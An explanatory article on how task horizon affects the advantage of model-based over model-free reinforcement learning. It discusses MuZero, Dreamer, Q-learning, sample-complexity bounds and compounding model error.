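# Task horizon and the advantage of model-based over model-free reinforcement learning

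## What model-based, model-free and horizon mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a neural network that controls a game character or a robot, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A model-based agent uses a model of its environment that predicts the results of its actions. Programmers may supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the agent may learn it. A model-free agent learns to output actions, or estimates of how good actions are, without an explicit model of the environment. Agents with a model have the stronger record in chess and Go, while model-free agents led in Atari video games for years. It is much less clear whether the difference between the two approaches grows, shrinks or stays the same as tasks get longer.

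Whether long tasks require planning, meaning simulating possible futures and choosing among them, affects more than the choice of algorithm. If they do, a model-free network that solves a long task must have learned to plan without being designed to, and training on ever longer tasks would be a way to produce networks that search internally. If well-tuned habits are enough, success on a long task doesn't imply that the network plans.

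One early result hints at the first possibility. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained an agent called MuZero that searches ahead before each move. When they reduced the search until the network alone chose the move, MuZero still played Atari games well, and they suggested that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". This is weak evidence of internal planning, because MuZero's network trains on the output of a planner. It can learn to reproduce the moves a search would find without searching, much as a strong chess player sees a good move at a glance.

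### States, values and discounting

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually described as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. A chess position nearly satisfies this assumption, but a single frame of a video game often doesn't, because a still picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. MuZero therefore takes the last 32 frames of an Atari game as input.

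A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given state. A value function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy. A Q-function gives the total expected reward if the agent takes a given action first and then follows the policy, so the agent can choose the action with the highest value.

Most agents give less weight to rewards that come later. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, once for every step of delay, so they maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), which is called the discount horizon. It is 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight shrinks quickly. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight and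 one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. At γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37%.

Agents mostly learn values by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If an agent values a state at 5, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state it values at 6, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, and the agent raises its estimate part of the way from 5 to 6.94. The agent can learn from every step without waiting for the end of the game. However, the target is itself partly a guess, and the effect of a distant reward tends to spread back one step at a time to the actions that earned it. An n-step return speeds this up by adding up n real rewards before using an estimate.

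### Four things called horizon

Papers on long tasks use the word horizon for several different quantities. A result about one of them may have little bearing on the others.

| Quantity | What it counts | Dreamer on the Minecraft diamond task |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | actions from the start of the task to its end | up to 36,000 (30 minutes) |
| Discount horizon | 1/(1−γ), roughly how far ahead rewards still count | 333 (about 17 seconds) |
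| Reward delay | steps between an action and the reward that depends on it | from almost none to however long a milestone takes |
| Lookahead depth | steps the agent simulates before it acts or updates its policy | 15 in training (three quarters of a second), none when acting |

The figures in the last column come from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), in which a model-based agent called Dreamer learns to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world, runs at 20 steps per second, and ends when the player dies or after 30 minutes. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to reach a diamond. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away has a weight of about 10⁻³¹, so the diamond adds practically nothing to the discounted return at the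 start of an episode.

The task is learnable with these settings only because the diamond is the last of twelve rewarded milestones. The agent gets one point for its first log, one for its first plank, and so on through the pickaxes and the furnace, each only once per episode. Reward delay therefore varies from action to action. The first piece of cobblestone earns a point immediately, but the further pieces needed for a furnace earn nothing until the agent has built it. If only the diamond were rewarded, the episode would be just as long, but the delay for early actions would be many thousands of steps.

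The task determines the episode length and mostly determines the reward delay, though a clumsy agent lengthens the delay. The designer chooses the discount horizon and lookahead depth. If an experimenter lengthens a walking robot's episodes from 1,000 steps to 10,000, with a reward at every step, the delay between a good stride and its reward may not change.

Go is the opposite case. A game lasts a few hundred moves, a small fraction of a Minecraft episode, but the only reward is the result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues use no discounting in board games (γ = 1, so the discount horizon is infinite). Minecraft is the longer task by episode length, but the delay before reward is longer for the opening moves of a Go game than for most of Dreamer's actions in Minecraft.

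*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the effective horizon as how much lookahead an agent needs to identify the best next action when later actions are random. Despite its name, it measures a task's difficulty more than its length.

### What an agent does with a model

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) divides the uses of a model by when planning happens. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates possible futures to choose its next action. A classic form is model-predictive control, in which the agent finds the sequence of actions that its model predicts will be best over the next T steps, takes only the first, observes the resulting state, and plans again. In background planning, the agent uses the model during training to produce simulated experience or learning targets for a policy,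 which may then act without planning. The oldest example is Dyna, from around 1990, which trains a model-free learner on transitions generated by a model.

Hamrick and colleagues say decision-time planning adapts quickly to new situations but may not be enough by itself for tasks that need long-term reasoning, such as Go or tasks with sparse rewards. They say background planning often learns from less data than model-free methods but is just as fragile in situations unlike the training data. This makes sense, because an agent trained this way acts using only a policy network.

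A model can also add more steps of reward to the targets a value function learns from. In the n-step return above, the n real rewards came from the policy the agent had when it collected them, which may be older and worse than its current one. A model can instead generate n rewards for the current policy, before the target relies on a value estimate.

All of these uses rely on rollouts, which are sequences of future states and rewards that the model predicts. The model predicts each step after the first from its own previous prediction, so any mistake becomes part of the input for every later step. This problem, called compounding error, is the main reason lookahead depth in practice tends to be a tiny fraction of episode length.

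### MuZero: searching a tree of imagined moves

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of chess, shogi and Go to search ahead. MuZero instead learns a substitute for the rules, made up of three functions. A representation function turns past observations (the board, or the recent Atari frames) into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy prior, which is the probability the network assigns to each action before any search.

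Before each move MuZero builds a tree of hypothetical futures by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats three operations, 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari:

1. Starting from the current hidden state, follow the tree downwards, at each point taking the action with the highest score, until reaching an action that the search has not tried yet.
2. Apply the dynamics function once to get the reward and hidden state that follow, apply the prediction function to get a prior and a value there, and add the new state to the tree.
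3. Send the result back up the path, updating the average value Q and the visit count N of each action along the way.

The score in the first operation is, very nearly,

Q(s, a) + 1.25 · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where P is the policy prior, N(s) the number of times the search has chosen an action at that state, and N(s, a) how often it chose this one. (The full formula has a logarithm in place of the 1.25, which at 800 simulations raises it by only about 0.04.) An action with a prior of 0.5 that the search has not tried after 16 visits to the state gets a bonus of 2.5. After nine tries the bonus would be 0.25, and Q, which MuZero rescales to lie between 0 and 1, begins to decide. So the search goes first where the network's habits point and then increasingly where the simulated outcomes are good. At the end MuZero picks a move with probability in proportion to how often the search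 visited it.

The visit counts also serve as a training target. MuZero takes a stretch of stored play, runs its dynamics function forward for five steps along the actions actually taken, and adjusts all three functions together. At each step, the predicted policy is trained to match the distribution of visit counts from the search, the predicted reward to match the real reward, and the predicted value to match a value target. In board games the value target is the final result. In Atari it is a 10-step return, which combines the next ten real rewards with the search's value estimate for the state that follows. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search then produces better targets for the network.

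Training only requires the hidden state to lead to the right rewards, values and policies. It need not contain enough information to redraw the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider this a major source of the method's efficiency, since models that reproduce every pixel use most of their capacity on detail that may not matter.

### Dreamer: practising in imagination

Dreamer does not search when it acts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, the *Nature* version of the work) describes its three networks: a world model that predicts outcomes, a critic that estimates their value, and an actor that chooses actions.

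Dreamer's world model compresses each image into a compact code and keeps a running memory of the past. It must predict the next code from this memory alone, before it sees the next image. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and it must be able to reconstruct the image from the code and memory. MuZero does not reconstruct images. Hafner and colleagues report in their 2023 preprint that Dreamer's performance depends mostly on the reconstruction signal and much less on the signals from reward and value. Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction objective to MuZero and found that its model became slightly more accurate but its behaviour stayed much the same. Both findings can be true, because MuZero already learns from a search that evaluates every action, and an agent without that signal has more need of another, such as reconstruction.

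During training, Dreamer encodes a moment from its stored experience and generates a rollout from there without interacting with the real game. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts what follows, and this repeats for 15 steps. (The text of both papers gives the prediction horizon as 16, which seems to count the starting state as well.)

The critic then evaluates the imagined rollout. The target for the last imagined state is the critic's own value estimate. The target for each earlier state, computed backwards from there, is the predicted reward plus a discounted mixture of 95% the target one step later and 5% the critic's own estimate. A little under half of the weight in the first state's target therefore still rests on the critic's estimate for the last state. The critic learns to predict these targets. The actor learns to make an action more likely when the rollout went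 better than the critic predicted and less likely when it went worse, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

In Minecraft, Dreamer's model rollouts cover three quarters of a second, and anything later affects the actor only through the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout. So although Dreamer is model-based, over a long episode it relies on a learned value to estimate future reward, as a model-free agent does.

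The actor can also learn without playing the real game at all. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns only from recordings. According to a revised edition of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the world model learns from 2,500 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, and the policy starts by imitating people, then trains in imagination. The drawback is that the model runs more slowly than its predecessors.

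### PPO, Q-learning and the trouble with replay

Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are the model-free baselines in much of the literature. Q-learning trains a Q-function by TD learning, where the target for an action is the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, with some randomness to explore. PPO trains a policy and a value function together. It collects data with its current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the value function predicted, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. It then discards the data and collects more with the updated policy.

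PPO's update is similar to Dreamer's in that both make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted. They differ mainly in that PPO learns from trajectories in the real game, while Dreamer learns from trajectories generated by its world model. When Hafner and colleagues compared the two in 2023, they gave PPO the same discount factor as Dreamer, 0.997, so that a difference in discount horizon could not explain the result.

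Q-learning is harder to classify because it does not need fresh data. It can learn from any recorded step (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), whichever policy produced it. Q-learning agents therefore usually keep a large store of past steps, called a replay buffer, and train on samples from it repeatedly. Dyna uses a model to predict what follows a state and an action, whereas replay looks up what did follow. The buffer acts as a crude model, accurate about the steps it contains but unable to predict any others. A learned model can also make predictions for actions the agent did not take. When a paper reports that a model-based agent needs less data, a model-free agent might have achieved some or all of that saving by replaying its data more often.

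Some of the advantage of model-based agents appears to come from replay. Schrittwieser and colleagues compare agents trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, using the median score across games as a percentage of a human tester's. IMPALA, a model-free agent that learns from recent play, reached 192%. LASER, a model-free agent of broadly similar design with a replay buffer, reached 431%. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of the model-based agent MuZero, reached 731%. The agents differ in other ways too, so the scores do not isolate the effect of replay, but they suggest that the choice of model-free opponent can matter about as much as the presence of a model. MuZero Reanalyze also depends heavily on replay. It searches old positions again with its latest network and uses the fresh results as the policy target in 80% of its updates.

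Model-free learning can also produce a model, which blurs the distinction between the two approaches. *Temporal Difference Models* (Pong, Gu and colleagues, 2018) trains a Q-function whose input includes a goal state and whose reward is minus the distance between the next state and that goal. When γ is 0, so that only the next step counts, the Q-value of an action is zero exactly when the action leads to the goal state. Querying the function for every possible goal would then show where each action leads, so plain Q-learning has produced a model of the environment. The paper then replaces the discount factor with a countdown, so that the function predicts how near the agent can get to a goal in τ more steps. At τ = 0 it amounts to a one-step model, and as τ grows it becomes more like an ordinary value function.

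An agent can usefully be called model-based if it has something it can query about the consequences of actions, and uses it in training, when acting, or both. AlphaZero and MuZero do both, while Dreamer uses it only in training. PPO and Q-learning with a replay buffer do neither, so they count as model-free.

### Measuring the gap

The gap is the difference in performance between a model-based and a model-free agent on the same task. It is meaningful only if we specify how much data and computation each agent had. Researchers measure it in at least three ways.

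Some studies compare final scores, after training long enough that more training would add little. Others compare scores after a fixed and usually small amount of experience, which matters most for robots and anything else that learns slowly or breaks. Still others train an agent on some levels of a game and test it on levels it has never seen. Hamrick and colleagues say that most work on model-based methods has concentrated on data efficiency or model quality, whereas they measured reward after a large fixed number of learning steps and in unseen mazes.

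The three need not agree. In 2018 Pong and colleagues reported the conventional wisdom that model-based agents learn faster and model-free agents end up performing better. A model can learn from every step, rewarded or not, because every step shows how the world works. But if the world is too complicated for the model to learn perfectly, the policy ends up fitted to the model's mistakes, and more data may not fix this. The two learning curves then cross, so which agent is ahead depends on how long they have trained. MuZero's results have since weakened the claim that model-free agents end up ahead, at least for games, though the size of the gap still depends on the amount of training. At 200 million frames, the median scores were 731% and 431%. For very long training, the best that Schrittwieser and colleagues list are 2,041% for MuZero and 1,921% for R2D2, a model-free agent that learns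 by Q-learning, although R2D2 had nearly twice as many frames.

The usual argument for expecting the gap to be widest on unseen levels is that a model that has learned how walls and monsters work in general might let an agent plan its way through a new maze. But MuZero's search uses a policy prior to choose which actions to explore and a value function to evaluate the states it reaches, and both were trained on the old mazes. Even an accurate model is little use if the value estimates at the end of each simulated path are wrong.

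Model-based and model-free agents also differ in how much computation they use. MuZero runs its dynamics function up to 50 times for each decision in an Atari game and up to 800 times for each move in Go, while PPO runs its network once per decision. Dreamer does its extra computation during training, when it fits a world model and generates thousands of imagined steps, and needs about as little as PPO to choose an action. A comparison at equal data therefore tends to favor model-based agents, but one at equal computing time can favor model-free ones.

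## The case that longer tasks favour learning a model

TD learning tends to pass a delayed reward back one step at a time, whereas an agent with a model can calculate the consequences of an action. If that difference matters, the advantage of model-based learning should grow with the reward delay and the discount horizon. The best evidence that it does comes from mathematical analysis, where researchers can change the horizon and hold everything else fixed.

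### A corridor with one reward

In each episode, an agent walks through a corridor of H cells from first to last, one cell per step, and receives a reward of 1 only on the final step. It has nothing to explore and no choices to make. The question is how many episodes it needs before its value estimate for the first cell reflects that reward. For simplicity, all estimates start at 0, there is no discounting, and each update replaces the old estimate with the target.

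A one-step Q-learner that updates each cell as it leaves it learns only the last cell's value from the first walk. The last cell's target is 1, but every earlier cell's target is a reward of 0 plus the estimate for the next cell, which is still 0. On the second walk the next-to-last cell gets a target of 1, but the cell before it was updated a moment earlier, when the next-to-last cell's estimate was still 0. The value therefore moves back one cell per walk and reaches the start after H walks. With 1,000 cells that takes 1,000 walks, although the first walk contained all the information. At a more realistic learning rate, where each update moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to its target, the first cell needs about 10,000 walks to reach half its correct value.

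With n-step returns, the target for every cell within n steps of the end includes the real reward, so the value moves back n cells per episode and reaches the start after about H/n episodes. For n = 10, that is 100 episodes. Setting n = H would take only one episode, but in a less trivial task such long returns include all the random variation in the episode and all the mistakes of the policy that produced it.

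A planner needs to walk through the cells only once to record which cell follows which and where the reward is. It can then compute the values in a single pass, working backwards from the end.

A Q-learner can do this too. If it stores the walk and replays it backwards, each cell's target already includes the reward when that cell is updated, so one pass carries the value to the start. The agent does the same arithmetic as the planner without predicting anything. The corridor therefore mostly shows the benefit of reusing experience in a good order, and a replay buffer is enough for that.

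The reply works less well when outcomes are random. Suppose one cell sometimes drops the agent through a trapdoor. If a learner overwrites its estimate at every update, the estimate reflects only the last episode it replayed. Averaging over outcomes requires a small learning rate, but then one backward pass no longer carries the whole value to the start. A model-based learner can count how often the trapdoor opened and use that frequency directly in its calculation.

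### How small errors add up

The corridor example also assumed exact estimates, but a neural network fits its targets only approximately. If every update leaves an error of ε, the estimate for a state contains its own error, plus γ times the error from the next state's update, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. The total is ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), which grows in proportion to the discount horizon, 1/(1−γ). An error of 0.01 per update becomes 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999, the latter far more than the value of a single reward of 1.

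This is the worst case, where all the errors have the same sign. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about 7ε at γ = 0.99 and 22ε at γ = 0.999. But the errors in Q-learning tend to be overestimates, because the target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. If two actions are both truly worth 0 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the target is too high by 0.5 on average. This excess is passed back to the estimate for the preceding state, where the same process adds more.

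Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this effect on a task they call a combination lock. It has H states in a line, and in each state one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the end. They trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, on stored data that covered the states evenly, so exploration played no part. They compared one-step targets with 64-step targets for values of H from 256 to 4,096.

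The one-step version got worse faster as H grew. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the task. Bigger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all. This is good evidence that errors accumulate in deep TD learning. It doesn't show that a model would do better, because Park and colleagues tested no model-based agent, the 64-step learner that did better is model-free, and a model's errors can compound too.

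### Counting samples

Theorists study whether the gap itself grows with the horizon by comparing how much data each method needs to reach a given accuracy. The simplest setting is tabular, where the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, and nothing it learns about one carries over to another. Theorists often also assume a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action on request, which removes the problem of exploration.

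For this setting there is a known minimum. Write |S| for the number of states, |A| for the number of actions, and let ε now stand for the largest error allowed in any entry of the Q-table. In the hardest tasks, every method needs a number of samples of the order of

|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²).

A simple model-based method achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. It estimates the probability of each next state from how often that state occurred, then computes the best policy for the estimated model.

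Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that the number of samples plain Q-learning needs grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1−γ)³ for the best methods. The best earlier analyses could guarantee only a fifth power for Q-learning. The paper also gives a task with four states and two actions in which Q-learning cannot beat the fourth power with any constant learning rate or with the standard schedule of decreasing rates.

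Q-learning needs more data than the model-based method by a factor of 1/(1−γ), the discount horizon. If the horizon goes from 100 steps to 1,000, the model-based method needs about 1,000 times as much data and Q-learning about 10,000 times as much. This is the most direct result in this area showing that the gap grows with the horizon.

The extra factor comes from the step in which Q-learning takes the highest estimate. Li and colleagues show this using the case of one action per state, where Q-learning reduces to plain TD learning. The number of samples TD learning needs grows with only the third power of the horizon, which is the best any method can do. So, at least in a table, Q-learning needs the extra samples because it overestimates values, not because it passes them back one step at a time. This is the same upward bias as in the example with two worthless actions.

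This gap can also be avoided without a model. Li and colleagues report that Martin Wainwright had already designed variance-reduced Q-learning, which needs a number of samples that grows with only the third power of the horizon. It holds one set of estimates fixed for a while, uses a large batch of samples to work out accurate targets for them, and then uses further samples only to learn small corrections. It still stores only values and no transition probabilities. The proven gap is therefore between plain Q-learning and better methods, some of which are also model-free. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) cites work that found almost no difference in data efficiency between the two families in tabular tasks where the agent has to explore. However, most deep Q-learning agents used in practice are closer to the plain version.

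Not every proven gap involves the horizon. In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2018) studied a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic. They compared how accurately two methods estimate the value of a fixed controller from one long run. The model-based method fits the linear dynamics and solves for the value, while the model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the value function directly.

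For a family of such systems with an n-dimensional state, the squared error of the model-based method is at most of the order of n²ρ²/(1−ρ²)³, divided by the length of the run. The squared error of the model-free method is at least of the order of n³ρ²/(1−ρ²)³, divided by the same length, so it is larger by a factor at least of the order of n. Here ρ is a number below 1 that measures how slowly disturbances die away, and 1/(1−ρ²) acts as a kind of horizon. Roughly, the gap arises because each step gives the model n equations, one for each component of the next state, for its n² unknowns, while the value function gets one equation per step for about n²/2 unknowns. The horizon term is the same in both expressions, so the model's advantage here comes from the size of the state and does not depend on how slowly disturbances fade.

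### Bounds that barely depend on the horizon

A more ambitious claim is that an agent that learns a model needs hardly any more episodes for long tasks than for short ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, proved a version of this for an ordinary algorithm. The agent has a list of candidate models. After each episode it keeps those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, picks the model and policy with the highest predicted reward, and tries that policy. If the prediction was too optimistic, the new data will count against that model.

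They measure regret, the total reward the agent loses over K episodes compared with always playing the best policy. Its main term is of the order of

√(V · d · log(KH|P|/δ)),

where V is the sum over episodes of the variance in total reward, d measures how hard the candidate models are to tell apart through exploration, |P| is the number of candidates, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The episode length H appears only inside the logarithm. With 1,000 episodes, a million candidates and δ = 0.01, going from H = 100 to H = 10,000 raises this term by about 7%. When the agent learns from a fixed dataset that covers good behaviour well enough, even the logarithm of H disappears.

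This seems to contradict the previous result, where even the best methods needed a third power of the horizon. The two mostly differ in what they count. Li and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total can reach 1/(1−γ), and they ask for the same absolute accuracy however large the total gets. If we measure error as a fraction of the largest possible total, two of the three powers vanish. The third is there because they count single steps, and an episode of about 1/(1−γ) steps contains that many. Counted in episodes, then, the best methods need roughly the same amount of data for long tasks as for short ones, while plain Q-learning needs an amount that grows in proportion to the horizon. (This is only rough, because a simulator that can start anywhere is more convenient than real episodes.)

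The result of Wang and colleagues relies on three assumptions. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, so a longer task doesn't have a higher maximum reward. The rules are the same at every step, so an episode ten times as long gives ten times as many observations of them. I think both are reasonable for most games, where walls and gravity work the same way in the first minute and the last. The third assumption, that the true model is among the candidates, is much harder to accept. Nobody can promise that for a neural network that predicts Minecraft, and the guarantee doesn't cover cases where every candidate is slightly wrong.

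The bound also doesn't prove that model-free agents must do worse. Wang and colleagues point out that the closest model-free methods have bounds that grow as a power of the horizon, but these are upper bounds, and a better analysis could lower them, as it did for Q-learning. The bounds also cover only the amount of data needed, and an agent that has to search all the surviving models for the most promising one could need an impractical amount of computation.

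### Exponential gaps

The results so far involve powers of the horizon. In two others, the model-free agent's disadvantage grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each extra step. Both rely on tasks in which the agent can't store a separate entry for every state and has to generalise across states.

To prove a lower bound that covers every model-free algorithm, Sun and colleagues first had to define the term. In their setting, the agent has a list of candidate Q-functions, policies or both, and one of them is right. They call an algorithm model-free if the only information it receives about a state is the scores that the candidates assign to it.

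They then built a task in which the agent turns left or right 20 times in a row and the state records each turn. At the end, an error mark replaces every turn that disagrees with a hidden sequence. The agent gets 1 point if there are no error marks and 0 otherwise. After one failed attempt, an agent that can read the final state knows which turns were wrong. Their model-based algorithm is more general than this shortcut, but the number of episodes it needs also grows only polynomially with H.

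The model-free agent has one candidate Q-function for each possible hidden sequence. All of them assign 0 to any final state with an error mark, because the reward there is 0. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a failed attempt with one wrong turn from one with twenty, and can only try the roughly one million sequences one after another. Sun and colleagues prove that any model-free algorithm that uses far fewer than 2^H episodes will, on some task of this kind, score at least half a point below the best policy with probability at least 1/3.

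The importance of this result depends on whether real agents see as little of the state as the definition assumes. If the agent keeps a separate entry for every state, the definition imposes no restriction, because the scores identify the state. Sun and colleagues also show that the bound no longer holds if the list of candidates includes Q-functions for a few other reward rules, such as one that gives a point when the fifth turn carries no error mark. The scores then reveal every coordinate, and the task becomes easy. A large neural network can represent very many functions, so it may well be closer to this longer list. The comparison also assumes that the model-based agent's list contains the true model, which is a stronger assumption than that a list contains the true Q-function.

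### A bound that also covers tree search

Another weakness of the earlier result is that its successful algorithm has to be told which family of tasks it faces. *Efficiency Separation Between RL Methods* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2023) uses a general algorithm instead. It also widens the class of algorithms that fail, which changes what the result means for planning.

Their task lasts H steps with two actions and has a hidden sequence of H−2 correct actions. A coin toss at the start sends the agent into one of two branches:

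- In the first branch, nothing the agent does has any effect. At the end it gets 1 point with probability 1/3 and lands in a particular final state, which I'll call the goal.
- In the second branch, the state records the agent's actions. At the end it changes to a list showing, for each action, whether it was correct. The agent gets 1 point only if all of them were, and then it lands in the same goal state as in the first branch.

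So an agent that acts at random will see the goal by luck in about one episode in six, but those episodes don't teach it how to reach the goal deliberately. In the second branch it almost never reaches the goal, but each episode shows which actions lead to which entries in the final list. The task is easy for an agent that combines what it learns in the two branches.

The algorithm that succeeds is goal-conditioned, which means that its policy takes a target state as an extra input. It works as follows:

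1. Act at random and store the episodes.
2. Pick the final state with the highest reward as the goal.
3. For each time step, train a predictor that takes the current state and the final state of the episode, and guesses which action the agent took.
4. Act by giving the predictor the goal as the final state and taking the action it guesses.

Each correct action appears in about half of the random episodes, so the predictor can learn the sequence one action at a time without ever seeing a complete success in the second branch. Pinon and colleagues prove that the number of samples and operations needed grows only polynomially with H.

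The algorithms that fail have two restrictions. They learn about the state that follows an action only through functions trained on earlier data, such as a value function, and those functions treat all coordinates of a state alike. The second restriction is fairly natural, since random initialisation gives a network no systematic preference for one coordinate over another. The final lists in the second branch have 1s in coordinates that were always 0 in the training data, because no action follows a final state and so final states are never training inputs. Every list also has the same number of 1s, so a function that treats coordinates alike cannot distinguish the failures, and the agent must try sequences one by one. Any such algorithm that makes far fewer than 2^H calls to the environment will fail with probability at least 1/3 on some task in the family.

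A call to the environment can start from any state the agent has already visited, so an agent that uses a perfect simulator for tree search fits the definition. Pinon and colleagues explain that the same is true of systems that train a network on the search results, as AlphaZero does. A search with exact rules still has to go through the possible endings, because no failed ending looks more promising than another. The bound therefore separates agents that use a model only to generate and score outcomes from agents that learn how outcomes depend on actions, rather than model-based from model-free agents.

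They also ran the task with neural networks. The goal-conditioned agent got 1,000 random episodes, while PPO and fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that repeatedly refits a network to its own targets, each got 50,000. As H increased, the two model-free agents soon failed, while the goal-conditioned agent kept succeeding at much longer horizons. These results fit reasonably well with the model-free agents guessing blindly. Half of PPO's 50,000 episodes go into the second branch, and 25,000 attempts are enough to find a sequence of about 14 or 15 actions, which corresponds to a horizon of about 17. The researchers tuned PPO at H = 17, fitted Q-iteration at H = 12 and the goal-conditioned agent at H = 45, where there are almost nine trillion sequences. They didn't run a tree search, so only the proof supports the claim about search.

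Pinon and colleagues list several other approaches that their bound doesn't cover. An agent can learn a smooth model of the environment and follow its gradients to see how a change in action would affect the outcome, instead of treating the model as a black box. A symbolic planner can reason about the rules themselves. An agent can also learn a value function that takes a goal as input, much like the temporal difference models of Pong and colleagues. The proof leaves open whether these approaches could solve the task efficiently, and Pinon and colleagues don't claim that all of them would.

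The design of the task helps the goal-conditioned agent a good deal. The first branch shows it the goal, without which it would have no target, and the second branch is completely predictable. Where chance affects the outcome, an agent that chooses the action that usually came before a good ending may copy actions that were merely lucky, and the paper warns that some methods of this kind go wrong under uncertainty. Still, the winning agent never simulates a step forward. If its success counts as evidence for learning a model, that model infers actions from outcomes, which is quite different from what MuZero or Dreamer learns.

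## The case that longer tasks favour model-free learning

Compounding error is the strongest argument for model-free learning on long tasks. When a model such as MuZero's or Dreamer's predicts from its own earlier predictions, a small early mistake can lead it to a situation that never happened, where its next prediction may be worse. A model-free agent that learns from n-step returns avoids this problem because the n rewards come from the environment. If a model's errors grow fast enough with the length of the rollout, they could cancel out its savings in data, and long tasks would favour model-free agents.

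Planning can make model errors more harmful. A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick plans whose reward the model overestimates, a problem researchers call model exploitation. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each plan's reward has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will then be about 2.5 above the true reward on average.

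### How much a small error can cost

The standard result on model error is the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in the real environment. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh.

Suppose the model has the right rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, but slightly wrong probabilities for the next state. This error is usually measured by total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a robot never falls in reality and the model gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step, the distance is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such distance for any state and action. Let V be the policy's true value, V̂ its value in the model, and Δ the largest difference between them in any state.

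1. The immediate reward is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what follows: V(s) − V̂(s) = γ(E[V] − Ê[V̂]), where E averages over the real next states and Ê over the model's.
2. Adding and subtracting Ê[V] splits this into γ(E[V] − Ê[V]) + γ(Ê[V] − Ê[V̂]).
3. The bracket E[V] − Ê[V] averages the same values over two distributions. Values lie between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), so moving ε of the probability changes the average by at most εR_max/(1−γ).
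4. The bracket Ê[V] − Ê[V̂] compares the two values in the same states, so it is at most Δ.
5. Therefore Δ ≤ γεR_max/(1−γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γεR_max/(1−γ)².

The discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears twice in the bound because a longer horizon gives the agent more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each error can affect more future reward. The table compares this bound with a sharper one by Lobel and Parr, for R_max = 1 and a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

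| Discount horizon | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 steps (γ = 0.999) | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

With a model error ε of 1% per step and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the simulation lemma's bound on value error is ten times the largest possible value, so it is uninformative. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual derivation adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step without limit, so the total soon exceeds 100%. They instead track how much probability the true and learned state distributions still share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε of it, so at least (1−ε)^t remains after t steps. If the model's rewards are correct, the value error is then at most R_max/(1−γ) − R_max/(1−γ(1−ε)).

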